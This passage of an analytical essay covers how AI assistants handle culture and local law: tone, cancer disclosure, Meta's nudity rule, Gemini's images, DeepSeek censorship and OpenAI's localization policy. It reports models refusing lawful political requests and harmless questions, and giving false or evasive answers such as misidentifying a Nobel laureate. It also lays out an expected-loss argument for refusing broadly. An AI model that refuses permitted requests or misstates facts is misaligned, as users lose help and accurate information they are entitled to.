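| "I'm sorry it still hurts. Please don't take them that often, though, because it would be an overdose. Leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." | The same |
| "It's good that you're keeping on top of the pain. Some people like to leave a little longer between doses, so you might glance at the leaflet." | Her plan is fine |

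The first two replies differ in manner, so an assistant could reasonably give the first to a user who likes bluntness and the second to one who doesn't. The third differs in substance, although every statement in it is true. An assistant that gave it could therefore follow OpenAI's rule that localization may change tone but not facts and still leave her in danger. A stricter rule would let the tone change only if she can still tell that her plan is wrong, how serious the mistake is, how sure the assistant is, and what she should do.

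Indirect language can still be clear. *Chotto*, literally "a little", is an ordinary way to turn someone down in Japanese, and a Japanese listener hears a refusal. An American who reads the literal translation may think the answer is maybe. Translating it as "I'm afraid not" can preserve the message. To check a localized version, a developer should ask people from the place what they would do after reading it, because comparing the sentences word by word won't reveal whether the message has changed.

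Softening can fail even between people who share a culture. In January 1982, as an Air Florida jet gathered speed on a snowy runway in Washington, the first officer remarked that an instrument reading didn't seem right. The captain disagreed, and the first officer conceded that the reading might be right. The plane hit a bridge soon after takeoff, and 78 people died. Under Brown and Levinson's formula, the captain's power over the first officer was a reason to speak gently, but Brown and Levinson also recognized that people drop politeness when something is urgent. People don't usually resent a stranger for shouting "Watch out!" An assistant that detects an overdose or a gas leak should say so plainly in every language, including those in which it would normally hint.

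### Who should hear a terminal diagnosis?

The line is harder to draw when people disagree about whether to give the information at all. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The researchers described a patient whose cancer has spread and cannot be cured.

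| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

In every group, at least 90% thought the doctor should tell the family the diagnosis, but people disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient. Ethnic group predicted the answers better than education did, though people within a group also differed a lot. Among Mexican Americans who spoke more English and mixed more with "Anglos", 83% wanted the patient to know, compared with 60% of other Mexican Americans. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those over 80 wanted this, compared with 52% of younger people.

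Openness about cancer is also fairly recent in the United States. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors said they did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% said that they did. Practice elsewhere may differ less from American practice than its reputation suggests. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a study that asked Japanese and American cancer doctors about telling children their diagnosis. Japanese doctors were more likely to leave disclosure to the family, but only 16.3% did so, compared with 6.9% of American doctors.

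The Los Angeles interviewers asked what should happen to "a patient", and people may want something different for themselves. In the same survey, Korean Americans tended to favor life-sustaining technology in general but not for themselves, according to *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics*, which follows up the survey with an interview of a 79-year-old Korean American. So the 47% figure doesn't show what share of a doctor's Korean American patients would want to know.

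Whether concealing bad news from a patient is a matter of manners depends on why people object to disclosure. *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life*, written for family doctors, notes that people in some places see disclosure as disrespectful, impolite or even harmful. A doctor can address the objection that it is rude by choosing her words carefully, sitting down and letting the patient's son stay in the room, but better wording won't address the objection that it is harmful. Families who oppose disclosure often say that the news would destroy the patient's hope, which is a moral reason for silence.

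There are also strong moral reasons against concealing a diagnosis. A woman with four months to live may want to refuse a painful treatment or make peace with her brother. If her family and doctors tell her she has an ulcer, they permanently take those choices from her. She may also find out anyway. Blackhall's group think it is probably impossible to deceive seriously ill patients completely as they get worse, and a patient who guesses the truth while everyone denies it has nobody to talk to. Telling a patient who wants to know also fails the tests for a convention, because silence would not serve her as well and her reason for wanting to know doesn't disappear when other families keep such things secret.

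These reasons support telling a patient who wants to know, but they don't justify forcing the news on one who has asked her doctor to speak to her daughter instead. Blackhall and colleagues observe that insisting on disclosure could be another form of the attitude that "doctor knows best". They recommend that doctors ask each patient whether she wants to hear about her illness and make the decisions, or would rather leave both to her family. CancerNetwork similarly describes autonomy as disclosing as much as the patient wants.

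Asking patients what they want to know is the best answer, and it is still a moral position. It lets two Korean patients receive different treatment because they want different things, but it doesn't let a family overrule a patient who wants to know, even where custom allows it. Some families will reject it for that reason. The question can also give the answer away. A doctor can reduce that risk by asking in private before the tests come back and mentioning that she asks everyone. A few patients would still rather she had never raised it, but causing them discomfort seems less wrong than deceiving someone who wanted the truth. A patient who chooses not to know has agreed that the doctor may withhold the diagnosis, but not that she may lie about it.

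Suppose a hospital in Los Angeles uses an AI interpreter, and a son asks it to translate "cancer" as "inflammation" when the doctor speaks to his mother. The interpreter should refuse, because the mother would believe she was hearing her doctor's words. It can tell the doctor about the son's worry, so that the doctor can ask the mother how much she wants to know. If instead she pastes her own biopsy report into a chatbot and asks what it means, she has chosen to find out, and the chatbot should explain the report in plain and kind language. It can ask before giving survival figures, which she may not want yet. The same applies to a patient in Oslo.

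### Guessing from language or country

An assistant that assumed Korean patients don't want to know would be relying on a stereotype, even if it had learned the stereotype from careful research. Medical writing can easily encourage such stereotypes. *End-of-life issues in the acute and critically ill patient* warns doctors not to assume that everyone in a culture shares its attitudes, but then states that Hispanic and Korean cultures regard decisions as the family's responsibility. In the Los Angeles survey, however, 45% of Mexican Americans said the family should decide about life support and 41% said the patient should. A model trained on such generalizations may learn them without learning how many people they don't fit.

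Language is an equally poor guide to the manners a user expects. Writing to a model in Persian made it better at taarof, the Iranian etiquette in which people often decline an offer before accepting it. But many people who write Persian grew up in Toronto or Los Angeles, and the heritage speakers in the taarof study met Iranian expectations only 60% of the time. If an assistant politely declined such a user's offer, she might take the refusal literally.

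When the answer matters, the assistant can simply ask. A curriculum for clinicians that the Catholic Health Association describes teaches them to ask every patient about her preferences, whatever her culture, which also avoids singling anyone out. But an assistant can't ask about everything, and users don't want to answer questions about forms of address before getting a train time. For small matters, it can follow the user's lead by answering *du* with *du* and brief messages with brief ones, and by remembering when someone asks it to be blunt.

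Matching the user's register works badly where people don't speak to each other in the same register. A Korean grandfather may use the most familiar speech level with a young shop clerk and would be shocked if the clerk used it with him. In Korean and Japanese, an AI assistant should normally start with an ordinary polite form and become more casual only if the user asks.

Users also may not have chosen their register. Someone who leaves out Japanese honorifics may be a nurse from Manila in her second year of lessons, and an assistant that takes her for rude or uneducated could treat her worse without anyone noticing. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) offers a way to check for this. In the study, people and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate the writers of paired native and non-native emails on qualities such as intelligence,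 trustworthiness and fluency. A lower score for fluency would be fair. If a model also rates non-native writers as less intelligent, its developer should fix that before letting the model adjust its manner to a user's Japanese.

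## Global defaults taken from one country

An assistant that can't tell what a user expects needs a default. A default often starts as a response to one country's writing, staff, laws or newspapers, then reaches everyone else because limiting it to that country would take extra work. Few defaults come from asking what would suit people everywhere. When the prompt named no country, most of the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested gave answers close to their own predictions of how Americans would answer.

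### How a local sensitivity spreads

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics* that a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of websites, books and articles. Countries that publish more of this text influence the model more, and some of it comes from governments. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that examined Chinese state-coordinated media in open training data. Several American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. So a model can absorb one government's language even if its developer works on another continent.

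Developers then train the model on examples people have written and on people's ratings of its answers. People also write the policy that the raters follow. If most of these people live in one country, they will mark down answers that offend people there and may miss an insult that a Korean would notice.

Legal and press risk makes the company even more cautious. Suppose the company loses *C* through fines or bad headlines when it answers a forbidden question, and loses *c* by annoying a user when it refuses a harmless one. If *p* is the chance that a question is forbidden, answering has an expected loss of *pC* and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*. Refusing has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*C* + *c*). If *C* is 99 times *c*, the company should refuse any question with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden, although nearly all the refusals close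 to that threshold will be unnecessary.

A scandal in the company's home market usually has the largest *C*. A Kenyan user therefore gets refusals designed to avoid trouble in Washington or Beijing. The same assistant may readily produce something that would cause a scandal in Nairobi.

Finally, a single rule for all countries costs less than a separate rule for each, because a company has to write, test and translate every rule and work out which users it applies to. Drawing precise distinctions within a single country also costs money. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a Chinese developer may find it cheaper to refuse political requests broadly than to reproduce the finer distinctions that Chinese censors make.

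### Meta's nudity rule

Social media companies had this problem before AI developers did. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits photographs that show "visible female nipples", with exceptions for contexts such as breastfeeding, protest and surgery. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts and recommend changes to its rules.

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerns an American couple, both transgender and non-binary, who were raising money for surgery and posted bare-chested pictures with their nipples covered. Moderators removed the posts as sexual solicitation, which Meta later admitted was a mistake. When the Board asked about Meta's nudity policy in general, the company said it did not ultimately base the policy on public morals, because moral standards on nudity "differ so widely across cultures and would not be implementable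 at scale".

A rule that treats women's chests as sexual and men's as unremarkable takes a moral position on nudity. Meta chose one standard and applied it to everyone. It wasn't the strictest standard among its users, since Meta allowed pictures of transgender and non-binary people that would offend many communities. Meta's Oversight Board counted at least 18 further factors in the internal guidance on nipples, some of which required moderators to look for surgical scars. Moderators still in doubt had to apply the stricter rule for women.

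The exceptions seem to reflect whose complaints reached Meta. Of the 130 public comments on this case, 97 came from the United States and Canada and one came from sub-Saharan Africa, partly because the couple were American. But when the Board considered a case about indigenous women in 2025, it received only three usable comments worldwide.

The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) covers four posts. Meta removed two that showed Himba women in northern Namibia, whose traditional dress leaves the chest bare. It left up a Brazilian political party's picture of Yanomami women after the party had appealed through a personal contact at the company. It also left up a German newspaper's picture. Meta had an unpublished exception for nudity customary among the people shown, but ordinary moderators couldn't apply it, so only accounts that qualified for extra review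 kept their posts.

One of Meta's two reasons for its rule was that nudity upsets some users. This doesn't hold among the Himba, for whom a bare chest is ordinary dress. Users elsewhere may still be upset, but a warning screen would protect them without removing the picture. The Board cited the UN Human Rights Committee's view that limits on speech to protect morals must not derive "exclusively from a single tradition".

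The other reason was that the women might not have agreed to appear online, and consent matters everywhere. The concern is serious here because outsiders had posted the pictures. The Board inferred consent from signs such as the women's looking straight at the camera, although it recognized that agreeing to a photograph is different from agreeing to its distribution. A woman who poses for a tourist may not know how many strangers will see her. But a rule against showing nipples protects consent badly, because it removes a bare-breasted picture that a Himba woman posts of herself and allows one that a tourist took secretly while her breasts were covered.

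The Board restored the Himba posts and recommended a public exception for customary nudity, which specialist teams would apply. In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), Meta agreed to reinstate the posts but said only that it was assessing whether the exception was feasible.

The same default would be harder to defend in an AI image generator. If a Namibian teacher asks for a drawing of Himba dress in 1900 for a history lesson, no real woman's privacy is at stake, and refusing would protect only the sensitivities of people outside the classroom.

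### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks, users were sharing images such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the images often downplayed or omitted white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that Google suspended the generation of images of people on February 22, as critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

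Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Gemini's users come from all over the world, so someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range but had failed to allow for requests where that was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image.

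Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics then blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a failed but good-faith attempt to show variety. Both explanations can be true, because an American employee can sincerely want to serve the world and still picture its diversity in American terms.

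Google's stated reason has some merit. A student in Lagos who asks for pictures of doctors and gets only white ones has a fair complaint. But her complaint is a reason to show her Nigerian doctors, which an American mix of races may not do. A representative sample of the world's people would be about three-fifths Asian. Raghavan doesn't explain how Google chose the range of people to show, so his account doesn't show whether Gemini was tuned to the world or to the United States.

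The concern behind the default applies elsewhere too, because pictures in any country can make one group look like the only normal people, but the groups likely to be left out differ. In India, pictures of professionals might leave out Muslims and Dalits, and adding a Black lawyer and a white one would not fix that. No one in any country has a reason to want a picture of a particular historical army to show kinds of people who didn't serve in it.

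### DeepSeek outside China

China's restrictions on AI come directly from the state. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The research institute CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

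People outside China use the same models, including those from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. How much the restrictions affect these users depends heavily on what they ask. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Liu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The table gives results for DeepSeek, except that Liu and colleagues' figures combine it with three other Chinese models.

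| Researchers | Request | Refused | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Answer questions about Chinese politics (in Chinese) | about 36% | about 22% of responses completely inaccurate |
| Qiu and colleagues | Comment on censored topics (in Chinese) | 1.9% | 11.1% of answers left out every key term |
| Liu and colleagues | Help with political activity in China (in English, four Chinese models) | 86.1% | |
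| Liu and colleagues | Help with the same activity in a foreign democracy (in English, four Chinese models) | 24.0% | |

A model can answer a request for comment blandly, which probably explains the low refusal rate in the second row. It is harder to give a bland answer to someone who wants help drafting or organizing a petition. The last two rows are the best evidence that the restriction concerns China in particular, since a model that was cautious about politics in general would have refused both sets of requests equally often. Kimi, one of the four Chinese models, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese.

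Refusal rates also understate the problem. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the DeepSeek-V3 model on 10,030 prompts that its sister model R1 had censored. V3 refused only 0.5% of them but gave stock pro-China replies that failed to answer another 12.9%. Someone who doesn't already know the facts may not notice that such answers are false or evasive.

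Chinese models also refuse more requests than censorship of organized protest would require. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify such requests instead, three of the four correctly labeled 95% of them as not organizing anyone. So the models can mostly make this distinction but often refuse anyway, as we would expect from the calculation about *C* and *c*.

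Some refusals have no plausible purpose. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Chinese models produced such refusals in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, but an analyst in Frankfurt would have no reason to expect them.

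Whether a restriction also applies outside China depends partly on where the developer put it. A filter on DeepSeek's servers doesn't affect a German firm that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines. If training built the restriction into the model's parameters, every copy carries it, including copies inside products whose buyers have never heard of DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of filters from those of training in their experiments.

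The legal reason for these restrictions doesn't apply to the German firm, which has no legal obligation to the Chinese regulator. Another possible reason is the real danger to a user who organizes a petition in China, which may help explain why American models also refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. But a warning would protect the user better than a refusal, and the danger doesn't justify misidentifying a Nobel laureate to a student in Toronto.

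### When caution follows the language

Models can also apply one country's political sensitivities to people elsewhere who write in its language. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One gave accurate accounts of the Tiananmen killings in English but refused to discuss them in Chinese. Someone in Vancouver who asks in Chinese would therefore get less information than a neighbor who asks in English, though both live under the same law.

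Refusals don't always follow this pattern. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that several models refused more often in English. But all nine models tested reflected the Chinese state's framing more often when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Some were from outside China, so Chinese regulation of developers can't be the whole explanation. Training text is a likely cause.

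American systems, too, seem unusually likely to refuse prompts about Chinese politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of prompts, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek both refused topics sensitive in China most often. Newer models may refuse less overall and still concentrate their refusals on one country.

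### The case for a single rule

Varying rules by place has serious problems, even though these cases make uniform rules look like a mistake. A company can publish a single rule, users can learn it, and journalists in any country can test whether the company follows it. Meta's unpublished exceptions were more sensitive to culture than its public rule, but the Himba posters couldn't have known about them.

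A single rule also treats people equally in one sense. If an assistant explains contraception to a woman in Lisbon but not to one in Manila, the woman in Manila can reasonably object that she has done nothing to deserve less help.

Uniformity can also protect a company from government pressure. In the week Google suspended Gemini's images, an Indian minister said that the chatbot's answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist might have violated Indian law (Eastern Mirror, 2024). A company that answers such questions the same way about every leader can tell him so. If it has already softened its answers for one government, the next will ask for the same treatment. The Oversight Board similarly warned that governments have used "public morals" as an excuse to violate the rights of minorities.

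The last argument is that companies guess badly about local norms. The German newspaper's picture illustrated an article about a Mayan village, but the woman in it appears to be Karo, from Ethiopia. Meta's experts allowed the picture on the grounds that nudity was customary among the people shown, although Mayan peoples have no such custom and the article never mentioned the Karo. The AI models that Eriksson and colleagues tested made similar errors and were often wrong about which societies are stricter.

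The argument about governments is weaker than it looks, because a government that controls a company's only rule can change it for everyone, which raises the stakes of controlling it. DeepSeek, for example, is silent about Tiananmen everywhere, and users in Toronto would be better off if it applied China's rules only in China. Equal treatment has a similar limit, since giving everyone the same false answer wrongs all of them.

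### A moral floor and uniform manners

The arguments for uniformity are most convincing when the reason for a rule holds everywhere. A ban on sexual pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them is part of a moral floor, the minimum that a company owes users and other people in every country. A Namibian woman has as strong a claim to that protection as an American woman. A rule against inventing facts about dissidents is also part of the floor. The company shouldn't weaken these rules because a government minister asks, and it can apply them without guessing anyone's culture.

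Uniform manners are harder to justify. Local practice determines which parts of the body people cover, which groups they notice are missing from a picture, and which words count as swearing. *Tabarnak*, from the word for a tabernacle, is a strong oath in Quebec but sounds quaint in Paris. An assistant can follow the same principle everywhere that it shouldn't swear at people who haven't invited it, but a single list of banned words will miss insults in some places and block harmless talk in others.

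Equal treatment doesn't require one list, because users who get different words can still get the same consideration. Predictability and the risk of bad guesses are still good reasons for caution, but they are better reasons to let users choose than to apply one country's taste everywhere. The Oversight Board suggested that Meta give people more control over how much nudity they see. An image generator could do the same with a setting that any adult can find and change, so that families in Windhoek and Ohio, or two families in Ohio who disagree, can each decide for themselves.

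## Local law as a reason for different behavior

A company can let users choose in matters of taste, such as how much nudity they see, but it can't let them opt out of their country's laws. Law is a third kind of norm, beside morality and convention. Companies often cite it as a reason to treat users in different countries differently, but how good a reason it is depends on the particular law.

### How law differs from morality and convention

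A convention ends when people stop following it, but a law can take effect before anyone obeys it, and a legislature can repeal it while everyone still does.

Lawyers traditionally divide offenses into acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, and acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them, such as parking without a permit on a residents-only street. Turiel's authority question makes much the same distinction. If the council ended the permit scheme, parking there would be fine, but murder would be wrong even if parliament legalized it. Many offenses are a mixture of the two. Driving dangerously past a school is wrong in itself, but driving at 33 miles an hour on an empty road is wrong mainly because the limit is 30.

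In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held in the *Summa Theologiae* that human laws derive from moral principles in two ways. Some follow directly, as the law against killing follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others settle a detail that the principle leaves open, which Aquinas called *determinatio*. For example, justice requires that wrongdoers be punished, but legislators have to choose the penalty.

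The legal philosopher John Finnis developed this idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). A community often has several reasonable ways to serve a moral aim and needs everyone to use the same one. Once a legitimate authority has chosen one, Finnis argued, people have a moral reason to comply even if they would have chosen differently. The same reasoning applies to moralized conventions, except that custom settles the choice instead of a legislature.

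Children need protection from companies that want their data, but no moral principle determines the exact age at which they can consent to its use themselves. EU data protection law sets the age at 16 and lets member states lower it to as little as 13. Belgium chose 13, France 15 and Ireland 16. An app that relies on consent should therefore ask the parents of a 14-year-old in France but not those of a 14-year-old in Belgium, and in doing so it treats both children properly.

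### What reason does a law give a company?

The age of consent to data collection is like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because people mainly need a settled answer. A company has a strong moral reason to comply with such a law. France sets the age at 15, and a company that thinks 14 would have been better has no excuse for using 14 there.

Other laws take a side in a moral dispute. Germany makes it a crime to display a swastika in public, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art, while the United States protects the display as free speech. Germans who support their law don't think the American rule would have worked as well. Laws on abortion and gambling often take a side too.

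A company can still have a good reason to follow each country's law within that country. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that when people disagree about justice but need a common rule, a vote respects them by giving each an equal say. A firm in San Francisco has no better claim than German voters to choose that rule for Germany. But this reason is much weaker in a country whose people can't openly criticize a law or vote out the politicians who made it.

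Some laws violate people's rights. In 2004, Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a foreign website about official instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo defended itself by saying it had to obey Chinese law.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. A clerk who hands money to a gunman is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. A law like the one Yahoo cited gives a company the same kind of reason, such as the threat of fines or the arrest of local employees. The employees' safety matters morally, but it doesn't follow that Yahoo had an obligation to give the police a journalist's name. To protect its employees, a company should keep both them and its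 users' data out of reach of such orders.

Aquinas thought that unjust laws don't bind in conscience, except perhaps to avoid scandal or disorder. Finnis similarly allows a secondary duty to obey an unjust law when disobedience would weaken an otherwise just legal system. These exceptions might justify putting up with an unfair license fee, but they would hardly justify helping to imprison a journalist.

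A law normally gives an AI a reason to behave differently only within the borders of the place that made it. For example, the Chinese rules behind DeepSeek's silence about Tiananmen normally give it no reason to stay silent in other countries. In 2019, the EU's highest court held that when Europeans win the removal of a link from searches for their name, EU law doesn't require Google to remove the link from those searches worldwide.

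### OpenAI's localization policy

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI published its policy on adapting its models to particular countries. Governments had told the company they wanted to build AI with OpenAI, not just get translations. One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

The policy lets ChatGPT vary its tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must say in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added. Thailand, for example, punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison. If a student in Bangkok asked for the main criticisms of the monarchy, ChatGPT could leave some out and cite Thai law as the reason, but it couldn't tell her that there were none.

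The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lets localization override principles above guideline level only to comply with the law. The matching sentence in the February policy omits this exception. If the February wording governs, a law can make ChatGPT leave facts out but can't make it distort them. If the exception governs, a law might also override the rule on objectivity. The difference would matter if a government ordered ChatGPT to describe peaceful dissidents as terrorists.

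Two of OpenAI's other commitments limit the exception. OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation in any deployment, with no exemption for uses that a law requires. It also promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, with no exception for local law. A gay traveler who asks whether he could go to prison for sharing a hotel room with his boyfriend should therefore get an answer. If a country banned that answer, OpenAI could keep its promise only by breaking the law or ceasing to operate there.

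A larger gap is that the commitments on localization, disclosure and safety-critical information apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and organizations that buy ChatGPT for their members, to follow them too, but doesn't require it. It reasons that anyone can use the consumer version instead, but a person who doesn't know that the chatbot on a ministry's website is hiding information has no reason to switch.

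### The version of October 2026

OpenAI replaced the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says it reorganized the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the section with these commitments unchanged, so the exception for legal compliance remains.

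Root-level rules are those that no developer or user can override. The new version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" as one of the things these rules are meant to prevent. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, though the previous version already mentioned violating laws there. The added emphasis makes the word "applicable" more important, since an American company's model may be answering a Brazilian user who is visiting Dubai.

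It also matters whose conduct the law restricts. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier revision, OpenAI had replaced a rule against promoting or facilitating illegal activity with one against actively doing things that violate the law. So where gay sex is a crime, an assistant that explains the arguments for legalizing it breaks the narrower rule only if the explanation itself is illegal.

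The new version separates style from substance more sharply. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, because style should depend on each user's preferences, language and culture. The rule on objectivity remains. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision. ChatGPT should present both sides' arguments unless she explicitly asks for a partisan view. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the new rules.

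OpenAI worries in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society. The worry is reasonable, but deferring to local law doesn't remove it, because a company that obeys a law against discussing gay rights has still made a moral judgment that obeying is acceptable.

### The planned version for the UAE

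Semafor reported the plan for a special version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the day OpenAI published its localization policy. OpenAI's partner is G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the brother of the country's president and his national security adviser. Little of the report comes from OpenAI itself. In Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, the claims have different sources:

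| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The country's government will use the special version | OpenAI officials |
| The version will suit the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes the chatbot will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
| The ordinary ChatGPT will stay available in the UAE, follow local law and inform users of restrictions | Semafor, without naming a source |

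The most alarming claim rests on one person's account of what the UAE hopes for, which doesn't show that OpenAI has agreed to it. The official claim matters because OpenAI's promises about disclosure cover its own consumer products, which may not include a version made for a government.

Whether an assistant should support a government's position depends largely on who uses it. A press officer drafting a statement needs an assistant that knows the government's position and can write in support of it, and nobody is deceived if readers know whose statement it is. But residents would be deceived if they used the same system to look up facts and took the government's line for a neutral answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* warns that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. Users have little chance to resist such changes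 if they don't know about them.

OpenAI has pledged never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the hidden standing instructions it gives a model. But Albergotti reports that OpenAI would make the UAE version by further training, which the pledge doesn't cover.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a finished UAE version since then. On November 2, 2026, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI after Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the emirate's crown prince, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* lists four agreements, on government services, energy, investment and education. Abu Dhabi also began converting its rules into machine-readable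 form. In the first pilot, AI helps check food imports against regulations, and officials make the final decisions. Localization is easy to justify here because importers need to know Abu Dhabi's own rules on labels and shelf life, but the pilot doesn't show how a chatbot would answer questions about the monarchy.

### Testing a ban on discussing gay rights

Albergotti also imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asks about gay rights might get a message that her request violates the law. He doesn't say that the country is the UAE.

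The government of such a country would probably say that it had taken a side in a moral dispute, as Germany did with the swastika. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, offers a way to check. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as the freedom to express opinions. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict these freedoms only on three conditions:

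1. Legality: a law provides for the restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, adds that the law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. Legitimate aim: the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. Necessity: the aim requires the restriction. The Committee takes this to mean that no milder measure would work and that the restriction is in proportion to the aim.

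Suppose an adult in Albergotti's imaginary country asks ChatGPT what rights gay people have in different parts of the world. The country's ban on "promotion" does poorly on the legality condition, because the word could cover a recruitment campaign, a history of the gay rights movement or a list of countries that allow same-sex marriage. A cautious company would block all three. If the company acts on an official's phone call instead of a published law, the restriction fails the legality condition outright.

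Protecting public morals is a listed legitimate aim, so the government can claim to satisfy the second condition. But the Human Rights Committee's objection to relying on a single moral tradition applies here as it did to Meta's nudity rule, and the Committee adds that such limits must not discriminate. The ban is weakest on necessity. An adult who reads about marriage law in Spain doesn't infringe anyone else's rights, and if the aim is to protect children, the government could restrict their access to explicit material without stopping adults from learning the law.

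The Committee decided a similar case in 2012. Irina Fedotova had displayed posters near a school in the Russian city of Ryazan, one of which said "Homosexuality is normal". A court fined her under a regional law against homosexual "propaganda" among minors. Russia argued that the law protected children's morals. The Committee found that Russia had violated her freedom of expression, because it had not justified restricting information about homosexuality while allowing information about sexuality in general. A ban on answering an adult's private question is harder to defend than a ban on posters near a school.

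Governments sometimes pass the test. In 1996, the Committee upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill Jews. It accepted that the restriction protected Jews from antisemitism. In later guidance, the Committee objected much more strongly to laws that punish opinions about history, so it might decide even this case differently today.

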